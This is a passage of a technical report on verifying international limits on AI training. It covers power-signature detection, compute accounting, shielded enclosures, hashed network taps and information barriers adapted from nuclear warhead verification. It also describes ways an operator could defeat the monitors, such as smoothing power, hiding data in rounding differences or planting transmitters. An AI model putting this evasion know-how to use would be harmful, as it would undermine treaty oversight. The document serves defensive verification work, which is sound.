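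Satellites and heat sensors are most useful for finding undeclared data centres. Even for that purpose, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track AI chips from the factory onwards, partly because a hidden data centre may be hard to detect.

### How ordinary engineering blurs the picture

A data centre that generates its own electricity takes less from the grid, or none. Wasil and colleagues note that placing a data centre in a power plant could defeat energy monitoring, but a company might also do this because a new grid connection would take too long. In either case, the grid's records would understate the site's consumption, and the plant's heat would make thermal images harder to interpret.

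Running several jobs at once also complicates the signal. If two jobs of similar size pause at the same moment, their power swings add up, but if one pauses while the other is calculating, the swings partly cancel. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes using this effect to protect the grid by adjusting when jobs start. A delay of a few seconds barely affects a job that lasts hours, but it can noticeably reduce the combined swing.

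Even a clear rhythm may not show which job produced it. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, large training runs cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times per second, and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, cycles 0.3 to 0.7 times. The ranges overlap, and a permitted run could have exactly the same rhythm as a forbidden one. The power-management circuit in the A100 they measured also produced its own slow rhythm whenever the workload varied.

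Operators are now removing the swings, for reasons that have nothing to do with secrecy. Meta's engineers wrote software that gives the chips meaningless calculations to do when they would otherwise be waiting. Ardestani and colleagues report that, on a training cluster spanning a whole site, this "completely mitigated" the pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%. Their evidence is a plot of the site's power, and a faster or more sensitive meter might still detect a faint rhythm. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes the company's use of a similar method on real training jobs.

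Nvidia has also built power smoothing into the GB200. An operator can set a minimum power level for each chip, up to 90% of its rating, and limit how quickly its power changes. In a simulation based on the H100 recording, Choukse and colleagues found that the highest setting would increase energy use by 10.5%. That setting would still let the chips' power vary over a range of at least 20% of the rating, so some of the rhythm could remain. Choukse and colleagues consider the feature's expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five-year service life, but Oracle's engineers put it at one to two years, depending on use, and do not consider it a long-term solution.

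Batteries and similar devices avoid the wasted energy. They charge while the chips exchange results and discharge while the chips calculate, which steadies the load on the supply. Choukse and colleagues favour putting this storage in each rack and combining it with smoothing on the chips, because storage large enough to cover the start and end of a whole job would be expensive. A job that lasts for weeks would still raise the site's average power throughout that time.

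These measures weaken the case for detecting training from power measured at the site boundary. Kimpson and colleagues' 96% detection rate for undisguised training came from simulated clusters whose power reached the meter without smoothing. They acknowledge that a large enough energy store would remove the signal. Meta's result suggests that an honest company could remove most of it with software alone, so a steady power reading from such a site would be very weak evidence against training. If the operator agreed, the verifier could bypass a battery by putting its meter between the battery and the chips. That would not work against Meta's software, which changes the power the chips draw.

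## Proposals for sensors inside the facility with the operator's consent

Several proposals would put instruments inside the hall that do not rely on the rhythm of training. Some would use them for compute accounting, to check that the operator's declared jobs leave no large block of computing time unexplained. An appendix to RAND's working paper describes how this could work.

### Three ways to account for computing time

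Baker and colleagues describe three methods, all of which start from a list of declared jobs that the verifier has checked separately.

The simplest method counts the hours the chips were running and assumes that the operator used them efficiently. Let *D* be the number of operations in the declared work and *R* the most operations a chip can do per second. Let *u* be the chip's utilisation, the share of its top speed that goes into the declared calculation. The declared work then accounts for

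*D* / (3,600 × *R* × *u*) chip-hours.

Suppose a declared training run took 10²⁵ operations on chips that can do 10¹⁵ per second. It would need 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 5.6 million at 50%. If the operator honestly achieved 40% but the verifier assumed 50%, about 1.4 million chip-hours, a fifth of the total, would be unexplained. If the operator secretly reached 50% while the verifier assumed 40%, the operator could use the spare 1.4 million chip-hours for a hidden run a quarter the size of the declared one.

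The uncertainty is far greater across all kinds of work. Baker and colleagues give a range for utilisation from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Over that range, the same 10²⁵ operations could take from 3 million to more than 270 million chip-hours. Large training runs are more predictable, and many reach about 50%. A verifier could narrow the range by studying similar clusters. It could also help an inefficient operator reach the assumed utilisation, but that would give engineering knowledge to a rival. The value of *R* may also be wrong if a chipmaker in the operator's country misstates the speed of its chips.

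Another method estimates the number of operations from the power the chips draw. If *P*(*t*) is the power at time *t*, and *e*(*t*) is the number of operations the chip performs per joule, the total is

∫ *P*(*t*) *e*(*t*) d*t*.

Power is easy to measure, but *e* changes with the number format, the clock speed, the temperature and the amount of data the chip moves. In the tests on an Nvidia A100 described earlier, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold. The verifier may therefore get only several possible totals from the meter, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was running inference. The operator would have to produce results that matched one of them.

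Utilisation also complicates this method during training, because chips often recalculate a value when fetching a stored copy from memory would take longer. The meter registers the energy used for both calculations, but the declared total counts only one. An agreement could limit these repeats. Banning them would make the accounts simplest but training substantially less efficient. Inference does not normally involve such repeats, so the power method suits it better.

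The remaining method compares physical signatures. The verifier counts a chip-hour as explained only if the chip's power draw or data traffic followed the pattern expected of a declared job. Of the three methods, this is the closest to the experiments on recognising training, and like them it needs good reference recordings. The verifier could make these by running the declared jobs on similar chips, but chips from the operator's country might contain hidden features that alter the result. A matching pattern also does not show how efficiently the chip worked. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that an operator could fit a job into fewer hours without changing its signature, but leave open whether this is feasible.

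The methods can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. For example, a new algorithm that pushed utilisation above the assumed level might also change the power pattern. For training, however, the strictest forms of the first two methods make conflicting assumptions. Counting hours assumes the greatest possible efficiency, while the strictest power estimate assumes no repeated calculations, which efficient training usually involves.

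### Meters, logs and declared jobs

A few standard electricity meters could measure a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors, which introduces error. Measuring each chip separately avoids this error but might require a new server design, with a sensor between every chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia was on course to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024, so a sensor for every chip would be a large manufacturing project. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. With either arrangement, inspectors would need to look for hidden power cables and generators that bypass the meters.

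The readings need not leave the site. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check device logs at nuclear facilities while the owner supervises, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for data centres. The owner could also take apart a random sample of the meters to confirm that they only took readings.

No meter can show that a declared job is real, so an operator could account for hidden work by listing the same job twice or adding useless steps to it. The verifier can test the list by re-running parts of the declared work. For a training run, it can choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training steps between them and check whether the result matches. This would take place on a separate cluster, where the verifier supplies the chips and the operator controls what data leaves.

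Matching results are not conclusive, because an operator might be able to construct records of training that never took place. One defence is to make the operator present the training data in a verifiably random order, which defeats any forgery that depends on a carefully chosen order. This defence does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks are possible.

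Some error will remain even if every part works. Baker and colleagues conclude that sensors outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. The same small share becomes more dangerous over time, because clusters keep growing and better algorithms let developers train a given model with less computing.

### Limiting leaks instead of listening for them

Compute accounting tracks what the chips did but does not show whether data left the hall. In May 2026, MIRI outlined defences meant to keep leaks within its limit of a few kilobits per second, so that the verifier does not have to detect and interpret every stray signal.

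The example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks. Cables, pipes and air pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and filters remove fast signals from the power lines. Inside the enclosure, the verifier's transmitters produce radio noise that the operator cannot predict. The verifier knows the noise, so it can subtract it from its sensor readings and still detect hidden transmissions. MIRI cites a demonstration in which ordinary radio equipment suppressed known noise by 39 dB. The verifier could also switch the noise off for brief, unpredictable moments to check for transmissions.

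The barriers weaken a hidden signal, the sensors force the sender to keep it faint, and the added noise helps mask it. MIRI calculated that limiting a 1 GHz band to 1,000 bits per second requires keeping the signal 62 dB below the noise. If the enclosure provides 30 dB of that, the added noise and the sender's need to avoid detection must provide the other 32 dB. The enclosure can therefore be much cheaper than a shielded room that provides 100 dB by itself.

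Other routes need their own barriers. Soft mounts beneath the racks and air gaps between them block sound that would otherwise travel through metal or concrete. Letting cooling water fall through air into a clear plastic tank can break the column of water that could carry sound, and can expose any cable hidden in the pipe. Equipment at the enclosure wall can convert the light in each optical fibre into an electrical signal and back, which removes data hidden in properties of the light that the verifier does not record.

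Emission monitoring is used for less in this design than in the experiments on recognising training. The sensors only have to detect transmissions that should not be there, and the evidence about training comes from the data cables. This removes most of the conflict between shielding and monitoring, since the verifier now wants the shield too.

MIRI estimates that parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, this is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections. Power filters are a major uncertainty because manufacturers now make them mostly by hand and to order, and MIRI could not establish what mass production would cost. Training also needs hundreds of fast optical links per group, and converting the light in all of them could add up to several per cent of the servers' cost.

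MIRI describes the design, which took only three weeks' work, as preliminary. It expects governments to want a prototype, and a team trying to defeat it, before they trust the design. MIRI's claim to have listed every physical route that matters is difficult to prove, and it invites readers to look for gaps.

### How many machines to inspect

The barriers work only if nobody has hidden a transmitter, an extra drive or a spare fibre inside the equipment. MIRI therefore also proposes unannounced inspections of randomly chosen machines. The table applies the earlier sampling formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to whole racks, where *p* is the fraction of racks altered and *n* is the number checked. It also shows the cost if inspectors had to destroy every rack they checked.

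| Racks checked | Chance of detection if 1% are altered | Chance of detection if 0.1% are altered | Value of racks at $4 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | $40 million |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | $400 million |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | $1.2 billion |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | $4 billion |

At 72 chips per rack, a cluster of 100,000 chips has only about 1,400 racks, so destroying enough of them to be confident is impractical. Most inspections would have to leave the equipment working. Inspectors could test an enclosure with a transmitter, or X-ray a component and compare it with a known-good one. They could reserve destructive tests for the cheaper parts where a device would be easiest to hide.

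The formula also assumes that inspectors never miss an altered rack they examine. If they missed half, the chance of detection from checking 300 racks would fall from 95% to 78%. MIRI is unsure whether even a complete teardown would favour the inspector over a state that had hidden something during manufacture.

MIRI's case for the design relies partly on deterrence, and assumes an operator that wants to cheat but has a lot to lose if caught. Such an operator should be deterred if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than five times the gain. An operator that expected a decisive military advantage from one hidden run, or only mild consequences if caught, might still take the risk.

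### Recording the traffic

MIRI designed these barriers to support network taps. RAND's paper and several later designs use taps because the data passing along a cable reveals far more about a job than its power draw does. The data is also far more sensitive, since it can include prompts, training examples and model weights.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes giving the verifier only hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from data. The same data always produces the same hash, and changed data almost certainly produces a different one, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash. The verifier stores the hashes as they arrive, and the operator keeps the data.

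*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes an inspection in which the verifier picks some of the stored hashes at random. The operator feeds the corresponding data into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. These computers confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the calculation that supposedly produced the data, check the job against the agreed rules, and release a brief verdict. An operator that cannot produce the data fails the check. Because the verifier already holds the hashes, the operator cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones the verifier wants to see.

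This arrangement uses the same sampling arithmetic as physical inspection, but checking 3,000 records takes much less work than dismantling 3,000 machines. If all 3,000 follow the rules, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all records break them.

Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because chips round off numbers as they work, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya thinks the operator can solve this by recording details such as the chip model, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes a large model's calculations repeatable with apparently little loss of speed.

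If computations cannot be repeated exactly, an operator could hide data in the small differences that the verifier has to tolerate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips answering users at full capacity could leak up to 40 million bits per second this way. That is thousands of times the limit in MIRI's design, and enough to send a terabyte in under three days.

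#### Taps in an air-gapped cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a device for clusters that serve customers. The device sits on the link between the data centre and the outside world. An air-gapped training cluster has no such link, so a verifier who wanted to examine its training would need to tap the internal cables that the chips use to pool their results and save copies of the model.

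According to Baker and colleagues, links between servers carry on the order of 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips are about ten times faster and often use proprietary technology, so adding a tap could mean redesigning the equipment. At these rates, taps would have to record random samples or process the data as it passed. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier's analysis also requires the keys.

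Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of using the collected traffic and chip instructions to show that a cluster ran only the declared program. Taps between servers would also miss a job that fitted inside one server, though a large training run would need many servers.

A tap records only the data that passes through it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* assumes that the monitored link is the only way for data to leave the cluster, and it leaves physical monitoring to others. MIRI's enclosures are meant to make that assumption reasonable. If the barriers were weak, an operator could send out the results of a hidden job by another route while the taps recorded everything else completely and accurately.

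Nobody has built the full tap. Its designers expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. Similar equipment already monitors stock exchanges and military networks. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, far below the 100 billion that one fast data-centre link carries.

### One device for two rivals

The operator may suspect that a sensor supplied by the verifier secretly stores or transmits the model, while the verifier may suspect that one supplied by the operator will report compliance whatever the chips are doing. Arms-control specialists have faced the same problem with nuclear warheads for decades. A warhead gives off radiation that can help confirm it is real, but a detailed measurement of that radiation would reveal its design.

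Specialists in warhead verification usually propose an information barrier. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes one that gives the inspector only a pass or a fail. The host must be able to confirm that the device leaks nothing, which specialists call certification, and the inspector must be able to confirm that the result reflects a true measurement, which they call authentication.

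Information barriers use one of two methods. The attribute method checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The template method compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, for instance one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. Tests for AI training divide in much the same way. A program that tests whether a chip is training checks an attribute, while Kimpson's monitor, which compares a chip's current with recordings of its declared work, uses a template. The template contains secrets, so the parties need a safe place to store it.

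#### Thirty years of prototypes

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) traces information barriers back to the late 1980s, when Brookhaven National Laboratory began work on a system called CIVET. US researchers later built a barrier for a joint project with Russia and the IAEA. It needed four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them. Its successor ran a version of Windows XP. From 2007, Britain and Norway developed simpler devices and published their designs.

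After about thirty years, no warhead authentication system had satisfied both the host and the inspector. The host had to be willing to point the device at a secret object, and the inspector had to trust the result, which might require examining the device afterwards. But a device that has measured a secret may still contain it, so the host has good reason not to hand it over. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) attributes the lack of practical warhead authentication for more than fifty years to concern about leaks.

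Modern electronics make tampering harder to detect. A processor contains billions of transistors, and researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a flaw by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing the circuit's layout. Cankaya notes that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal such a flaw.

Kütt and Glaser tried to avoid the problem by using an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped all of them. It is also unlikely that anyone sabotaged it forty years ago to defeat a device that nobody had yet designed. Their system sorts gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the count in each band, *Mᵢ*, with the template's count, *Tᵢ*:

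*χ*² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*.

A large total means that the objects differ. With laboratory radiation sources, the computer detected subtle differences in two to three minutes.

A few groups have tried to keep secret information out of electronics altogether. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a test of a method for physically comparing two objects without revealing anything about their design to the inspector.

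#### A barrier without a computer

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built the newest design from about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, with no processor or software. Each component is large enough to X-ray or cut open.

The test passes a beam of neutrons through an object. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so the pattern of arrival times depends on what the object contains. The device counts only the neutrons that arrive during two periods agreed in advance. One period corresponds to an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and the other to an energy at which the test materials have no strong absorption. The inspector receives only the two counts and compares their ratio with the ratio for a genuine object.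 A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness also sits in the beam so the counts do not reveal the design.

The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference of six times the combined measurement error. Only 15 of the 500 components ever carried the detailed signal, so the host could concentrate on those.

Kowitt and colleagues also adopt a way to check the equipment. The inspector supplies *n* identical copies, the host destroys all but two to examine them, and the parties use the two survivors interchangeably. If two copies have been altered, the chance that both survive is

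2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

or about 2% for ten copies and 0.5% for twenty. A single altered copy would survive more often, with a probability of 2/*n*, so comparing the two survivors matters as well. The calculation assumes that the host recognises an altered copy when it takes one apart.

Kowitt and colleagues used simple metal plates, and a real warhead would be harder to measure. They do not say how the parties would certify the parts, and they leave the detector, power supply and neutron source for later work.

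#### What carries over to AI

A current sensor on a GPU's power cable could be about as simple as these devices, but the analysis is harder to simplify. Gargiulo and Kulp's program took 30 measurements of each recording and passed them through many decision trees, which is far more complex than comparing two counts. A warhead's design also stays fixed, whereas an AI developer may change its software every week. Kowitt and colleagues concede that their device must be physically altered before it can measure anything new.

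Conditions are also less favourable in a data centre than in a warhead inspection, which can be over in minutes or hours with both parties present. The sensor would have to work for months in a building that the operator controls, so it would need cameras, seals or guards. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties use identical, published designs that are as simple as possible, and that the operator watch the sensors being made and scan them before installation.

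Cankaya does not expect rival states to agree on one trustworthy chip, so each side uses its own. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, sends the same data to both sides' computers. When the verifier's computer produces a hash, another splitter gives the operator a copy to check against its own calculation. The operator's equipment then re-sends the hash at a time the operator chooses, so that the verifier's device cannot hide a message in the timing. A further splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator has not changed the hash. Both sides have to trust the splitters, which contain no circuits and are easy to inspect.

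The operator, the verifier and a third party would each supply a small cluster to examine the operator's data, and no verdict would leave the room unless all three clusters agreed. A rigged cluster could still leak one bit through a false disagreement, so the parties would have to limit how many disagreements they tolerate.

The examination room needs much stricter protection than the training hall. A leak of a few kilobits per second from the hall is tolerable because the operator already has the weights, and the verifier only wants to prevent a large hidden transfer. In the examination room, the verifier's own computers handle the operator's secrets, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room may need only three racks, so heavy shielding and constant guarding are more affordable there.

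Cryptography might eventually make the room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the weights. Generating these proofs is slow. In one demonstration, proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on a data-centre GPU. Cankaya calculates that 100 such GPUs, in a fleet of 200,000, could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. A day without a failed proof would give 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. These figures are for inference, and proving a training run would be a much larger task.

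Cankaya also wrote MIRI's leakage study and is the lead author of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*. The three designs fit together well partly because they share an author, and they rely on common assumptions that other engineers have barely begun to test. Cankaya presents the system overview as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes.

### What happens after an alarm

A mismatch between two hashes could come from a cheating operator, a software error or a stray particle that flipped a bit in a memory chip. Cankaya argues that treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy an agreement, while accepting every excuse would remove the deterrent. Before relying on the system, the parties would need to learn its normal error rate. They would also need to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends with a finding of either malfunction or cheating. Cankaya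 does not specify the details of that procedure.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would require special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse secret data. The five-year estimate may be optimistic, since nuclear specialists worked for decades on a narrower problem without producing a device that both sides accepted. However, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state, so those specialists never had a treaty that depended on their producing such a device.
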